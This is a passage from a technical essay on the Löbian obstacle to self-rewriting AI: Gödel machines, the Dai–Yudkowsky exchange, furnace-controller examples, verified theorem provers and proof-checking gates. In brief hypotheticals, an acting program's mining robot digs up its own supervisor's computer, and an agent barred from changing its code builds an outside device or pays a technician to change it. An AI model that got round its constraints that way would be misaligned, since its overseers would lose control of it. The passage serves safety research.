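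The new searcher need not differ much from the old one. The machine might change how it divides time between searching and solving, change the order in which it tries proof techniques, or add proved theorems to its axioms to save time. It might even change its utility function, if the change is an improvement under the old one. Schmidhuber expects that rewrites will often speed up parts of the searcher and rarely remove it. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the brief time the change takes.

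Readers asked him what would prevent destructive changes once the first rewrite had replaced the searcher. He answered that the target theorem compares entire futures, so any proof of it also shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it leads to. He described this as collapsing all "meta-levels" into one.

This correctly describes what such a proof would establish, but it doesn't make the proof easier to find. If the new program will rewrite itself based on further proofs, a proof about its whole future must also cover the results of those rewrites.

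### The exchange between Dai and Yudkowsky

Members of SL4, a mailing list on the future of technology, discussed this problem in October 2004. Yudkowsky had argued that before switching to a new proof checker, a Gödel machine must apparently prove "if the checker accepts P, then P" for every statement P. This is a reflection principle, and Löb's theorem prevents a consistent axiom system from proving it about a checker of its own proofs.

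*A difficulty with AI reflectivity* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a message dated 21 October, quotes two proposals for requiring a weaker proof. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested proving that whenever the new checker accepts P, either P is true or the old checker would have accepted it. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, thought that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of a new prover, which is to prove the same theorems faster. The machine would then need to show only that the new prover proves exactly the same sentences as the current one.

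Dai's condition concerns what two programs accept, not whether what they accept is true. When the new prover is identical to the old one, the condition is trivial, but the corresponding reflection principle is unprovable.

Yudkowsky replied that Schmidhuber's machine has to prove an increase in utility, and that getting the same answers faster may not be an increase. He imagined a machine whose solver keeps pressing a button that delivers the equivalent of a painful electric shock, so that doubling its speed doubles the shocks. To count extra speed as an improvement, the machine needs a premise that the existing system works. That premise may be an ordinary fact if it is about the solver, but if it is about the prover, it amounts to saying that what the prover accepts is true, which brings back the original difficulty.

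He then sketched a repair that would separate the proof checker from the rest of the machine. Rewrites of the rest would have to raise expected utility, assuming the checker accepts only correct theorems. A rewrite of the checker would face a different test, that the new checker accept only proofs the old one would accept. Yudkowsky pointed out that the interface between the two parts would have to stay fixed, so the machine could no longer modify all of itself. The old system would also need to contain a full copy of itself together with the new test, and he warned that the unformalised scheme might have a catastrophic flaw.

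Even a working repair would not have satisfied him, because he wanted to understand how an AI could weigh classical mathematics against intuitionistic mathematics, which does not assume some classical laws, such as "every statement is true or false". If a machine's new checkers may accept only what its old ones accepted, the machine can never move to a stronger system.

Dai answered that the division would be unnecessary if the designers chose the axioms carefully. The only way to prove that a new checker increases utility would then be to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs, but faster. He conceded that the machine would miss many improvements and could not correct mistakes in its axioms, such as a carelessly defined utility function. On 22 October, Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. He had never seen a formal system for expected utility, and proving that a shortcut will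 *probably* help seemed to him a different kind of problem from proving that it always gives the right answer. He thought it would be harder still to prove that a program has high expected utility if the program itself proves such things.

Others on the list doubted that a machine should insist on proof. In a message of 19 October, Ames (2004) argued that people accept a reasonable level of doubt, and that designers could avoid the difficulty by choosing an arbitrarily small level for a machine. Goertzel, in a passage to which Yudkowsky replied on 22 October, called the missed improvements a limitation of the theorem-proving approach. He wrote that a system that tolerated contradictions would avoid this limitation but would carry obvious risks.

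Schmidhuber notes that real hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would work with statements that are only probably true. He says this avoids some consistency problems. But using probabilities doesn't remove self-reference, and the procrastination paradox reappeared in a system that used them.

### Copying the prover but not the rule

When the discussion resumed on LessWrong in 2011, some participants thought Dai's condition had solved the problem. Critics replied that the condition would let a machine copy its prover but not the rule that allowed the copying.

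Suppose the designers supply the premise Yudkowsky demands by letting the machine assume, when it judges an action, that A is consistent. The new rule, R, permits an action if A proves "if A is consistent, the action is good". As in the furnace example, "the action is good" is a universal statement.

A machine that follows R can approve a successor that acts on plain proofs in A, because if A is consistent, every universal statement it proves is true, so everything the successor does is good. But the machine can't approve a successor that also follows R. That successor takes an action whenever A + Con(A) proves that the action is good, because assuming Con(A) as a premise has the same effect as adding it as an axiom. To approve it, the first machine needs the consistency of A + Con(A), but it can assume only Con(A), and A + Con(A) can't prove its own consistency.

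So rule R approves a successor with the same prover and a weaker rule. It is the descending chain again, with only one step.

The critics' argument defeats the version of Dai's proposal that relies on the premise, but not the comparative test itself. The relaxed test accepts a successor without any premise about consistency if the successor has the same prover and the same rule, and does exactly what the old program would have done.

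As a result, a Gödel machine could replace itself with an identical program and yet not build the same program as a second machine beside it. When it considers replacing itself, the same program appears on both sides of the inequality, so the program's unknown future decisions cancel. When it considers building a second machine, the alternative is a world without that machine, so those decisions don't cancel, and it has to show that the second machine's actions would do some good.

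### A faster searcher reads more proofs

Dai's condition compares the theorems that two provers can find, but a machine with a deadline acts on what its prover finds in time. Suppose a simplified Gödel machine, A₁, has 100 hours to work on a problem. It spends the first 50 hours examining pairs, each with a program and a supposed proof that the program would do better than A₁. It examines 20 pairs an hour, or 1,000 in all. If it finds a valid proof, it turns into that program. If not, it runs its original solver for the other 50 hours.

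A successor, A₂, differs only in having a faster proof checker. It examines 40 pairs an hour, or 2,000 in the same 50 hours.

On the first 1,000 pairs, A₁ and A₂ accept and reject the same proofs, and A₁ can show this by comparing its code with A₂'s. After that, A₁ would start its solver, while A₂ would check another 1,000 pairs and might find a valid proof in pair 1,500 and turn into a third program, A₃. Switching to A₂ is safe only if A₃ really is an improvement, so A₁ must prove, for each extra pair, that if the pair's proof is valid, the proof's conclusion is true.

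A₁ could do this by examining the extra pairs itself, but that would take another 50 hours. To save that time, it would need a general reason to think that valid proofs have true conclusions, which is the reflection principle it can't have.

Limiting the length of the proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. For any fixed n, A can prove "if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ" by checking every possible proof, but this takes far too long. A length-bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that, roughly, A can give a short proof of that statement only if φ itself has a short proof. If A₁ can prove directly that A₃ is an improvement, it can rewrite itself as A₃ without first becoming A₂.

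With unlimited time the two provers prove the same theorems, so they are equivalent in Dai's sense, though the machines themselves are not equivalent. Most people would call A₂ an obvious improvement on the grounds that valid proofs can be trusted, but A₁ can't use that justification.

The argument is informal and hard to formalize, because A₁ has to rule out harm only when A₂ reaches the extra pairs without first turning into something else, and it is difficult to prove anything about when that happens. The argument also leaves open that a Gödel machine might find another justification for a faster searcher. But it counts against Schmidhuber's suggestion that doubling the searcher's speed may be easy to justify, because the value of the extra speed depends on what the machine does with the proofs it now has time to read.

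### A program that is merely twice as fast

One reader of this argument questioned whether A₁ must assume its own consistency even in the simplest case, where A₂ is the same program with a needless delay removed. All of A₂ runs twice as fast, and removing the delay plainly doesn't affect the results.

The answer given was that it depends on how A₂ uses the time it saves:

| Program | Hours of search | Pairs examined | Hours of solving | Solving done, in A₁'s hours |
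|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| A₂, searching no further than A₁ | 25 | 1,000 | 75 | 150 |
| A₂, searching for as long as A₁ | 50 | 2,000 | 50 | 100 |

In the second row, A₂ reads the same 1,000 pairs and gives all the time it saves to the solver. A₁ can approve this version if it can prove that the solver never does worse with more time. That is an ordinary claim about the solver, though it is false for the solver that presses the shock button. In the third row, A₂ also reads the extra 1,000 pairs, and A₁ again has to show that acting on them would do no harm.

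According to the reply, the machine can make many ordinary speedups without any self-trust, but it loses the ones that would compound. Suppose it could double the speed of its searcher in the first quarter of its life, double it again in the next eighth, again in the next sixteenth, and so on. The searcher would examine the same number of pairs in each stage, because the time halves as the speed doubles. After ten doublings, it would be 1,024 times as fast, with just over half of the machine's life left. It might then find a solver that the original searcher could not have found in the full 100 hours.

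The faster-searcher argument removes the obvious justification for each of these steps. On this view, a Gödel machine may end up only about twice as fast as a comparable machine with a fixed searcher.

Fallenstein and Soares reach a more favourable result for a similar design. They expect that an advanced system would often have reason to modify itself while leaving most of its architecture intact. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the external world, their agent can justify such minor changes, but they run into the Löbian obstacle during the proof.

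### A fixed searcher with a replaceable acting program

If a machine can't justify changing its searcher, its designers could keep the searcher fixed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed such a machine, made of two programs. The acting program, O, controls what the machine does in the world and at first does nothing. The searcher, M, never changes. It has a utility function and assumptions about the world, and it works through all the proofs in some formal system. When M finds a proof that another acting program has higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with that program. When M proves that the current O is the best possible, it stops.

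Hutter's earlier algorithm HSEARCH is a fixed searcher for well-defined problems such as factorising whole numbers. As Schmidhuber describes it, it goes through proofs to find programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit, while spending most of its time running the program with the best limit found so far. HSEARCH takes at most slightly longer, say 1 per cent, than the fastest program that provably solves the problem, plus a possibly enormous fixed time that doesn't depend on the number being factorised. It never has to prove anything about its own proofs, because the programs it accepts only solve the problem and can't change the searcher.

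Schmidhuber objects that such designs can never reduce the fixed overhead. The proposal's defence was that a fully self-modifying machine might take a century to find its first rewrite, and M could use the same century to find an acting program that improves itself. Most of the speedup would then happen inside O.

This works if the new acting program improves itself without relying on its own proofs, as a verified compiler does when it compiles itself. It fails if the new program also searches for proofs in M's formal system and rewrites itself when it finds one. M would then have to prove that those proofs lead to good actions, which is the same problem the furnace controller had in installing a faster version of itself. Comparing the new program with the old one doesn't help, because the original O does nothing and so has no proof search to compare with the new program's. M could approve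 a program that uses a weaker theory, but that program would have the same restriction on its own successors.

The proposal's author also acknowledged another weakness, which is that M's assumptions treat the two programs as if they were outside the world, so M may overlook what O can do to the hardware. For example, if O controls a mining robot, the robot could dig up the computer that M runs on. Another participant objected that any solution would require M to reason about itself after all, because M would have to consider the effects of O modifying it. The author agreed.

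The strength of this objection depends on what M has to prove. If M may weigh damage to itself against other benefits, it has to estimate what its own future searches are worth, and so make the same comparison as a Gödel machine. If the designers forbid such damage, M must prove that the new acting program never alters M's memory or hardware. That is a universal statement about the program's actions, and M can prove it without assuming its own proofs are sound.

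If both programs share a computer, the hardware can block O from writing to M's memory, whatever O does. Protecting M from a mining robot is harder. Unless a fence or an automatic cut-off can keep the robot away, the proof would need an accurate model of the robot's surroundings.

Under such a prohibition, M stays at its original speed unless people replace it. They could check a faster version from outside, using whatever mathematics they accept, as CakeML's developers did for each new version of their compiler.

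## Keeping, speeding up or strengthening the proof checker

A program that acts on proofs relies on a proof checker. When the program rewrites itself, it can keep that checker, replace it with a faster one that accepts proofs of the same theorems, or adopt one with stronger axioms, and each choice needs a different justification.

### One proof system for every later program

A reader of *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* argued that verification will make self-improvement safe only if it also deals with the Löbian obstacle. Chlipala answered that designers can choose one formal system at the start, with a fixed syntax for formulas and proofs and a fixed algorithm for checking them. Every later program must come with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that one exists. Nobody then has to develop a new formal system or prove one consistent.

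The furnace controllers could work this way. Let K be a checker for proofs in a theory T, and let Good(a) now apply only to temperature settings. The designers give A₁ two rules:

- Heat the furnace to temperature a only after K has accepted a proof of Good(a).
- Install a program q only after K has accepted a proof of Keeps(q), the statement that q follows both of these rules.

Keeps appears in its own definition, but the template device from Tarski's theorem supplies a formula that works:

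∀t ∀a ∀r [ (Heats(q,a,t) → Shown(q,Good(a),t)) ∧ (Installs(q,r,t) → Shown(q,Keeps(r),t)) ].

Heats and Installs describe what q does at step t, and Shown(q, φ, t) means that by step t, q has given K a text that K accepted as a proof of φ. Running q for t steps determines whether each of these holds, so Keeps(q) is a universal statement about a program.

To prove Keeps(A₂), A₁ reads A₂'s code and confirms that every command to heat or install comes after a successful call to K. This proof doesn't depend on whether the sentences K accepts are true. A₁ can therefore install an exact copy of itself, or a version with a much faster search, which its original rule did not allow.

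The people outside still need to infer truth from proof, but only once. Suppose T is consistent and A₁ follows both rules. If A₁ installs A₂, K has accepted a proof of Keeps(A₂). Any universal statement that a consistent theory proves is true, so A₂ also follows both rules, and the same argument applies to A₃ and every later program. Good(a) is also universal, so every temperature that any of them chooses is safe. The single assumption Con(T) covers any number of rewrites, whereas the chain of weaker theories used up an axiom for each rewrite.

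Carneiro lists four assumptions behind a program that compiles whatever comes with a valid proof. The theory must be sound, compilation must preserve behaviour, the program must check proofs by the theory's rules, and it must carry out the compilation algorithm correctly. Only the last two require inspecting the program's code.

### What the agent still cannot conclude

A₁ can follow its rules without proving that A₂ will keep the furnace below 900 degrees. If its goal is a safe furnace rather than valid proofs, it has no general argument in T that installing A₂ serves that goal. It can prove that A₂ will have a proof of Good(a) for every temperature A₂ chooses. To conclude Good(a) from this, it would need the reflection principle that Löb's theorem rules out.

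This disagreement came up in an online debate about MIRI's research. A critic suggested requiring a safety proof with every modification, and didn't mind losing safe modifications that have no proof. A defender replied that MIRI's work starts from this proposal. The critic trusted the first program because it would install only programs with safety proofs, and a program with a safety proof is safe. The first program can't use that reasoning itself, but the defender thought it would need to, because neither the program nor its designers could examine the design of the millionth program, which the 999,999th would write. The first program and its designers would both need a general reason to think that programs produced this way are safe.

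With the two rules, the designers have such a reason and A₁ does not need one, since its second rule does not test whether installing a program is good for the furnace. A₁ does need one when it has to choose between programs by their results. Suppose it could install A₂ or A₃, both of which provably follow the rules. To choose the one that will waste less fuel, A₁ has to predict what each will do with proofs it has not found yet, and the rules do not help it do that.

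Yudkowsky and Herreshoff knew that an agent can avoid the obstacle by using one standard for changes to itself and another for actions in the world, but they objected that the two are hard to separate. Attaching a new processor, for example, changes both the agent and the world. An agent forbidden to make some change to its own code might also build an outside device that makes the change for it. In the furnace example, the designers would have to decide which standard applies when A₁ pays a technician to fit a new control chip. If this counts as an action in the world, A₁ needs a proof that the result will be good and faces the original obstacle again.

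One reader of their report proposed a scheme much like Chlipala's, and asked whether it was too severe a drawback that no program in the series could ever improve its basic logic. This is a small loss for compilers and other programs with their own specifications. Each new version needs only a proof that it meets its specification, and a theory such as ZFC can already express and prove what compiler verifiers need. The loss may be larger for an agent with open-ended goals.

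### A rule and an axiom

Chlipala's reply also allows a program to come with only a proof that a proof exists. Suppose K accepts a proof of Prov_T(φ), where φ is Keeps(A₂), but nobody has a proof of φ itself. The designers could then let A₁ treat φ as proved. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, distinguishes this kind of rule from the corresponding axiom.

| | Rule | Axiom |
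|---|---|---|
| Form | from a proof of Prov_T(φ), conclude φ | if Prov_T(φ), then φ |
| Can someone use it when Prov_T(φ) is only an assumption? | no | yes |
| New theorems | none, if T is right about which proofs exist | Con(T), among others |
| Possible gain | shorter proofs | more theorems |

If T proves Prov_T(φ) and that statement is true, then T already proves φ, so the rule adds no theorem. The assumption that T proves only true statements of this form is the same one that proofs of termination required, and it is stronger than Con(T). For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves that PA proves 0 = 1, and therefore that PA + ¬Con(PA) does too. Adding the rule to this theory would make 0 = 1 a theorem.

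The axiom adds theorems even to a sound theory, because its instance for 0 = 1 gives Con(T). The rule adds none, because it applies only to provability statements that T has already proved, and a sound T never proves Prov_T(0 = 1).

The rule can make some proofs enormously shorter. Harrison describes a sentence φ equivalent to "every proof of φ in T is longer than a certain length", say 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If φ had a shorter proof, φ would be false, and T could prove this by checking that proof, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, φ is true. φ can be proved in T by checking every text of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, but that proof would be too long for anyone to write down.

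T nevertheless has a short proof that φ is provable. If φ has a proof within the limit, it is provable, and if it has none, the exhaustive check is itself a proof of φ. The rule then gives φ immediately. Harrison points out that nobody knows whether sentences like this occur in ordinary mathematics or verification.

The rule has a limitation that matters for self-rewriting. Let T′ be T with the rule added. If T is right about which proofs exist, T and T′ have exactly the same theorems, but T can't prove this. In T′, a proof of Prov_T(φ) leads to φ, and T can prove that it does. If T could also prove that everything provable in T′ is provable in T, it would prove

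Prov_T(Prov_T(φ)) → Prov_T(φ).

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Prov_T(φ) for every φ, including 0 = 1. So a gate that works in T and follows Wei Dai's condition has to reject a checker for T′, even though that checker accepts the same sentences as the checker for T.

Researchers working on the proof assistant Nuprl considered two ways to use the rule repeatedly. The first was an infinite sequence of logics, each of which can apply the rule to proofs in a neighbouring one. The second was a single logic in which each use of the rule has a number, and any use inside the proof it refers to must have a smaller number. This is a countdown much like the one in the chain of weaker theories. Harrison knew of no practical application of either method.

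### Procedures that a prover verifies before using them

A theorem prover can often reach a conclusion faster by calculating than by writing out a proof. Harrison gives the example of a logic whose only connective is "if and only if". A formula in this logic is provable exactly when every letter in it occurs an even number of times. For instance,

p ↔ (q ↔ (p ↔ q))

is provable, because p and q each occur twice. A checker that counted letters would accept it in one step, while a proof from the axioms takes several. To justify the counting, someone has to prove once that every formula with even counts has an ordinary proof.

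Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore added such a facility to their prover NQTHM in 1981. NQTHM's logic is first-order and has no explicit quantifiers. Users write a function that simplifies formulas, and the prover must show that the simplified formula has the same value as the original, whatever values the variables take. It then compiles the function and runs it without producing the individual proof steps. Boyer and Moore used this for a function that cancels terms in equations, for example turning x + y + z = y + w into x + z = w. One of them proved the function correct in a day.

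Their correctness theorem compares the values of two expressions and doesn't mention proofs. The values come from an ordinary recursive function that evaluates encoded expressions. Tarski's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the function covers only part of the language.

### Milawa

Jared Davis extended the idea to the whole proof checker. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a system that begins with a simple checker, Level 1. This checker accepts only proofs made of the most primitive steps, and people can judge its correctness by reading it. *A “Self-Verifying” Theorem Prover* (Davis and Moore, 2009) describes its logic, which has induction, recursive definition, a few rules for "or" and "not", and a rule for substituting into variables, along with axioms for equality and 52 axioms about the programming language Lisp. One of the Lisp axioms is that the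 first part of the pair (x, y) is x. The variables stand for objects such as numbers and lists, so the logic is first-order.

Ten more checkers follow, up to Level 11. Each accepts kinds of step that the one before it does not, so proofs become shorter. The last accepts a whole series of replacements of equals by equals as a single step. For each level n, Davis proved

∀d ∀φ [ Checkₙ(d, φ) → ∃e Check₁(e, φ) ],

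where Checkₙ(d, φ) means that Level n accepts d as a proof of φ. Anything a higher level accepts therefore has a Level 1 proof. Moore, in *Milawa*, stresses that nobody has to produce that proof, because Davis proved that it exists.

The order of the work avoids circularity:

1. Davis used the full theorem prover, without trusting it, to find a proof of this statement for each level.
2. The prover wrote out the proof about Level 2 in steps that Level 1 accepts, the proof about Level 3 in steps that Level 2 accepts, and so on.
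3. Level 1 checked the proof about Level 2, and the system switched to Level 2. Level 2 then checked the proof about Level 3, and the process continued to the top.

Going through the levels keeps the proofs to a manageable size. A proof about Level 11 written entirely in Level 1 steps would be far longer.

None of these theorems is a reflection principle, so Löb's theorem doesn't block them. They show that if one checker accepts a formula, there is a proof of it that another would accept, but none of them establishes that what Level 1 proves is true. Milawa needs something like the rule discussed earlier, because after each switch it treats a formula as proved when it has shown only that a Level 1 proof exists. Its users have to assume that Level 1 is right about such existence claims.

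*A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2011) puts the original checker at 800 lines and 100 functions, and the full prover at 2,000 functions. Bootstrapping took 13,000 theorems. *A Verified Lisp Implementation for A Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2016) describes a 4-gigabyte proof file that took 16 hours to check on one widely used Lisp system and 22 hours on another.

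Those Lisp systems were unverified, so Magnus Myreen built a verified one called Jitawa to replace them. It translates Lisp functions into machine code as it runs. Jitawa is 7,423 processor instructions long, and its HOL4 proofs are about 30,000 lines. Checking Milawa's proofs on Jitawa took 128 hours, eight times as long as on the fastest alternative, because Jitawa's compiler does almost no optimisation. Jitawa read the proof file faster, in 79 seconds instead of 716.

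Davis and Myreen (2015) then proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, 1,700 lines of Lisp, implements the logic correctly. The kernel includes the command that replaces the checker, so the proof covers the switches between levels. Together with the proof about Jitawa, this gave a theorem about machine code, which states that if the processor starts with enough memory, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only formulas that are true under the semantics defined for Milawa's logic in HOL4. The theorem assumes that the processor model is accurate and that the hardware, the operating system and the small C program that starts the system work correctly.

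Because of the soundness proof, people no longer have to judge Level 1 only by reading it. That proof had to come from outside Milawa, in a stronger theory. HOL4's higher-order logic is strong enough, but so is first-order ZFC, which is stronger still. Milawa could verify its faster checkers itself because those verifications did not require a proof that its axioms are sound.

### Harrison's case against reflection in provers

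Harrison argued in 1995 that provers rarely need verified shortcuts. He preferred the design of Edinburgh LCF, a prover Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. There, any program may search for a proof by any method, but only a small kernel can create a theorem. The HOL system he discussed has eight primitive rules. Users can add any procedure without proving it correct, since a faulty procedure may fail to produce a theorem but can't produce a false one.

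Harrison found that critics, who usually complained that forcing every proof through a few simple rules is hopelessly slow, gave neither theory nor measurements to support this. Much of the time goes into search, which needs no formal inference. A program may examine millions of possibilities before it finds a proof that may itself be short. Similarly, factorising a number is hard, but checking the factors takes one multiplication. Most users also spend longer thinking about a proof than waiting for the computer.

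Harrison tested the claim on a difficult case, a method that checks circuits by storing logical formulas as compact diagrams. Running every step through the kernel made it about 40 times slower than a direct program, but he thought slowdowns of this size seldom decide whether a problem is feasible. He conceded that arithmetic with large numbers could slow down more, because the kernel has to derive sums that a processor computes in one instruction.

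He also pointed out that researchers working on reflection had proved a mathematical function correct and then run a program that looked like it. Boyer and Moore took care over the differences between the two. For example, whole numbers in their Lisp silently wrapped round when they grew too large, so Boyer and Moore wrote an addition function that failed instead. But they had no formal proof that the compiled code matched the function. At the time, NQTHM was the only major prover to have used reflection in practice, though its users rarely used it.

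Jitawa later closed the gap for Milawa, though this took those 30,000 lines of proof and a much slower Lisp. This answers the objection that nobody could verify the code that actually runs. It does not show that the shortcuts were necessary. Milawa avoids expanding every proof into primitive steps, but its timings do not settle Harrison's question of whether any useful procedure becomes impractical when a kernel checks each step.

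Harrison's argument suggests that keeping the checker fixed may limit self-rewriting software less than it seems to. A program can replace its search methods any number of times without proving anything about them, provided that the kernel checks the results. If the slowdown stays within a constant factor, the program runs slower but can still prove the same theorems. That factor could still matter under a deadline, as with the Gödel machine that had 100 hours to find a better solver.

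Konrad Slind proposed another way to speed up HOL, and Harrison considered it promising for simple procedures. Suppose f is a slow procedure that sends every step through the kernel, and g is faster code that skips the kernel. If someone proves that f and g always return the same formula, the prover can use g instead. This equivalence theorem compares two programs and does not need a formula for provability. It is the same kind of statement as semantic preservation for a compiler.

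### Changing the program or changing its specification

F*, a programming language whose type checker can verify many theorems about programs, is an example of a self-checked system that people want to change. A checker's approval of itself isn't enough to show that it is correct, because a program that approved everything would also approve itself. The blogger ezyang explains in *The new Reflections on Trusting Trust* that the developers of F* first proved its type checker correct in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. The verified checker could then check its own code against a specification.

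If the developers later write a faster type checker for the same type system, the old F* checker can certify it without further work in Coq. But if they change the type system itself, they have to revise its soundness proof, which exists only in Coq. Otherwise F* might certify a checker that correctly implements unsound rules.

### Adding axioms

A checker with stronger axioms is meant to accept sentences that the old one could never prove, so it fails Dai's condition. Suppose the proposed change replaces T with T + Con(T), where T is consistent. The old checker can't prove that the new theory is sound, or even consistent, since either proof would give a proof of Con(T) in T.

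A weaker gate would require only a proof in T that if T is consistent, so is the enlarged theory. Gödel proved a result of this kind when he showed that adding the axiom of choice to the other axioms of set theory can't introduce a contradiction. But the gate would admit the false axiom ¬Con(T) and refuse the true axiom Con(T). T can prove that if T is consistent, so is T + ¬Con(T), because this is Gödel's second theorem carried out inside T. It can't prove the same about T + Con(T), because T + Con(T) would then prove its own consistency.

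In 1939, Alan Turing studied the effect of repeatedly adding consistency statements to a theory, continuing past every finite stage. Harrison recounts Turing's result that the resulting theories, starting from PA, together prove every true universal statement about numbers. A program can't simply follow this process to strengthen itself without limit, because someone has to choose a description of all the theories so far at each infinite stage, and no program can tell in general which descriptions are legitimate.

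### Provers that verify provers

Kumar proposes self-verification as a benchmark for theorem provers, comparable to self-compilation for compilers. Full self-verification would have to show that the prover's code follows the rules of its logic and that those rules never lead to a falsehood. Gödel's theorem implies that a consistent prover cannot prove the second part in its own logic.

In 2006, Harrison carried out much of the second part for HOL Light, a prover he had written. He proved two consistency results, each of which avoids Gödel's limit by using a different logic from the one it proves consistent. The first uses the full logic of HOL Light to prove the consistency of the same logic without its axiom of infinity. Without that axiom, finite sets are enough to interpret every type, and the full logic can collect all of them in one infinite set. To prove the full logic consistent, Harrison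 had to add an axiom that provides a collection large enough to contain an infinite set, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL Light can form each set in this sequence, but without the added axiom it can't prove that any single collection contains them all.

Harrison's formalisation left out the rules that let users define new constants and types. Kumar, Myreen and others extended it, which led to Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Its developers proved in HOL4 that any theorem Candle's machine code produces is true under the usual meaning of higher-order logic. The proof covers the definition rules and the compiler. It still assumes a universe of sets large enough to interpret the logic, because Candle and HOL4 implement essentially the same logic and HOL4 can't prove that such a universe exists. An earlier reflection principle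 for HOL4, from 2015, needed a similar assumption, comparable to the existence of an inaccessible cardinal.

Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a checker for the proof assistant Lean, written in Lean. By 2024 it could check Lean's whole mathematical library and ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original C++ checker. Carneiro had also begun to formalise Lean's rules and prove that the checker follows them, but had not finished the proof. Completing it would remove worries about programming mistakes in the checker but would not show that Lean's rules are consistent. Showing that requires assumptions beyond what Lean can prove.

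MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, does something similar for Rocq and has gone further. Its developers wrote a type checker for the core of Rocq's language and proved in Rocq that it accepts exactly the programs and proofs that the rules allow. The checker often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computing both until nothing is left to simplify, so it might run forever unless every such computation ends. This property implies that Rocq's logic is consistent, which Rocq can't prove about itself if it is consistent, so the developers added the property as an axiom.

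The four projects differ in what they leave unproved. Lean4Lean sets consistency aside, MetaRocq assumes a property that implies it, and HOL Light and Candle derive consistency from the existence of a larger universe. A self-rewriting program would also need some such assumption to adopt stronger axioms, and could not prove it from the axioms it already had.

### Amin's gate for changes to an interpreter

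In Amin's prototype, each change to the interpreter must come with a Lean proof that it is a conservative extension. Nobody therefore has to trust the proposer, which may be a person, a search program or a language model.

The prototype stacks interpreters in levels. The user's program runs at level 0, and its interpreter is at level 1. One memory cell at level 1 holds the rule for applying a function to its arguments. To let a number multiply whatever follows it, the user's program submits a new rule for that cell, along with a proof. The gate between the levels passes the proof to Lean's kernel. If the kernel accepts the proof, the system overwrites the cell with the new rule.

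The proof exists because the old interpreter could not apply a number to arguments, so the change affects only expressions that had no useful meaning before. The change that doubles every numerical result would alter the results of old programs, so it has no such proof, and the kernel rejects it before it reaches the running system.

If each change to the interpreter preserves the meaning of everything that worked before it, then so does any sequence of changes, and the resulting interpreter is still a conservative extension of the original. The argument resembles the induction for self-compiling compilers, except that here the language may grow between rounds.

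The gate's standards can change too. Each gate applies a policy stored at the level above, and a program can modify that policy only through the gate one level higher. A program can also propose changes to how level 1 runs, which the gate at level 2 must approve. Lean's kernel stays fixed throughout, so it never has to approve a stronger version of itself.

A policy of conservative extension would let a proof checker adopt new definitions and shortcuts like Milawa's that add no theorems. It would reject Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, as a new axiom, because T can already express Con(T) but can't prove it. Amin includes new axiom schemes among the changes a gate could consider, and allows gates to have other policies. A gate that admitted Con(T) would need evidence from a stronger theory, or from people who already believe that T is consistent.

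## Logics that allow some trust in their own proofs

None of the gates described so far could prove its own theory consistent. But Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply only to systems that meet certain conditions, and logicians have built systems that fail one of them. Such a system can prove that its own proofs are reliable in some sense, though often a weaker one than the reflection principle that the furnace controller A₁ needed to install A₂.

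### Arithmetic in which products may not exist

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic. In work published from the 1990s on, the logician Dan Willard built theories that have slightly too little for the theorem to apply and that prove their own consistency. Their basic operations are subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the number they start from. Such a theory can express 6 × 7 = 42 as 42 ÷ 7 = 6, but it can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

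This matters because theories code proofs as numbers, and long proofs need large numbers. Doubling the number 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times gives a number with more than 300 digits. A theory that proves that any two numbers have a product can therefore prove in a few lines that enormous numbers exist. The usual proof of Gödel's theorem relies on this when it turns a proof of φ into a longer proof that φ is provable.

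Willard adds an axiom stating that the theory, including that axiom, proves no contradiction. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent. Willard proved that his theory stays consistent, but the proof uses ordinary mathematics from outside the theory. The theory's own proof of its consistency is just the axiom itself, so it gives no new reason to believe the theory is consistent.

If the theory guarantees that any two numbers have a sum but not that they have a product, it can prove only that no contradiction follows by proofs that don't use lemmas, which can be vastly longer than ordinary proofs. For it to prove the same about ordinary proofs, the guarantee of sums must be removed as well.

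Willard's theories can include suitable translations of PA's universal theorems, so they can prove a lot about what never happens. They are weak on ∀∃ statements, and can't even prove that a program for multiplying numbers always returns an answer. Knowing that a theory is consistent is also less useful to them. The argument that a consistent theory's universal theorems are true requires the theory to reproduce calculations of any length, and a theory that can't prove large enough numbers exist can't show that this is always possible. Willard's theories prove only an approximation to a reflection principle, so A₁ might know that A₂'s theory was consistent and still be unable to approve A₂.

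### Checking one proof at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov keeps all of PA. In work published from 2019 on, he questions whether the single sentence Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency. On his account, PA is consistent if each proof, taken one at a time, does not end in a contradiction.

He describes a procedure that verifies this for any given proof D. It finds the most complex formula in D and picks a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. Such a definition always exists in arithmetic. The procedure then writes a proof in PA that every line of D is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, D does not end in it. PA also proves that the procedure succeeds for every D.

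This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because PA still doesn't prove Con(PA). Each proof gets a definition of truth suited to its complexity, and no definition in arithmetic covers them all. Weaver's earlier argument established something similar, but it holds even for inconsistent theories. Artemov's procedure gives a better reason in each case, though PA can't then conclude that no proof ends in a contradiction.

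A self-modifying program needs that conclusion because A₁ has to decide about A₂ before A₂ has found any proofs. If A₁ could wait for A₂ to produce a proof that 800 degrees is safe, A₁ could check the proof and would need no assurance about consistency.

### Assertible instead of true

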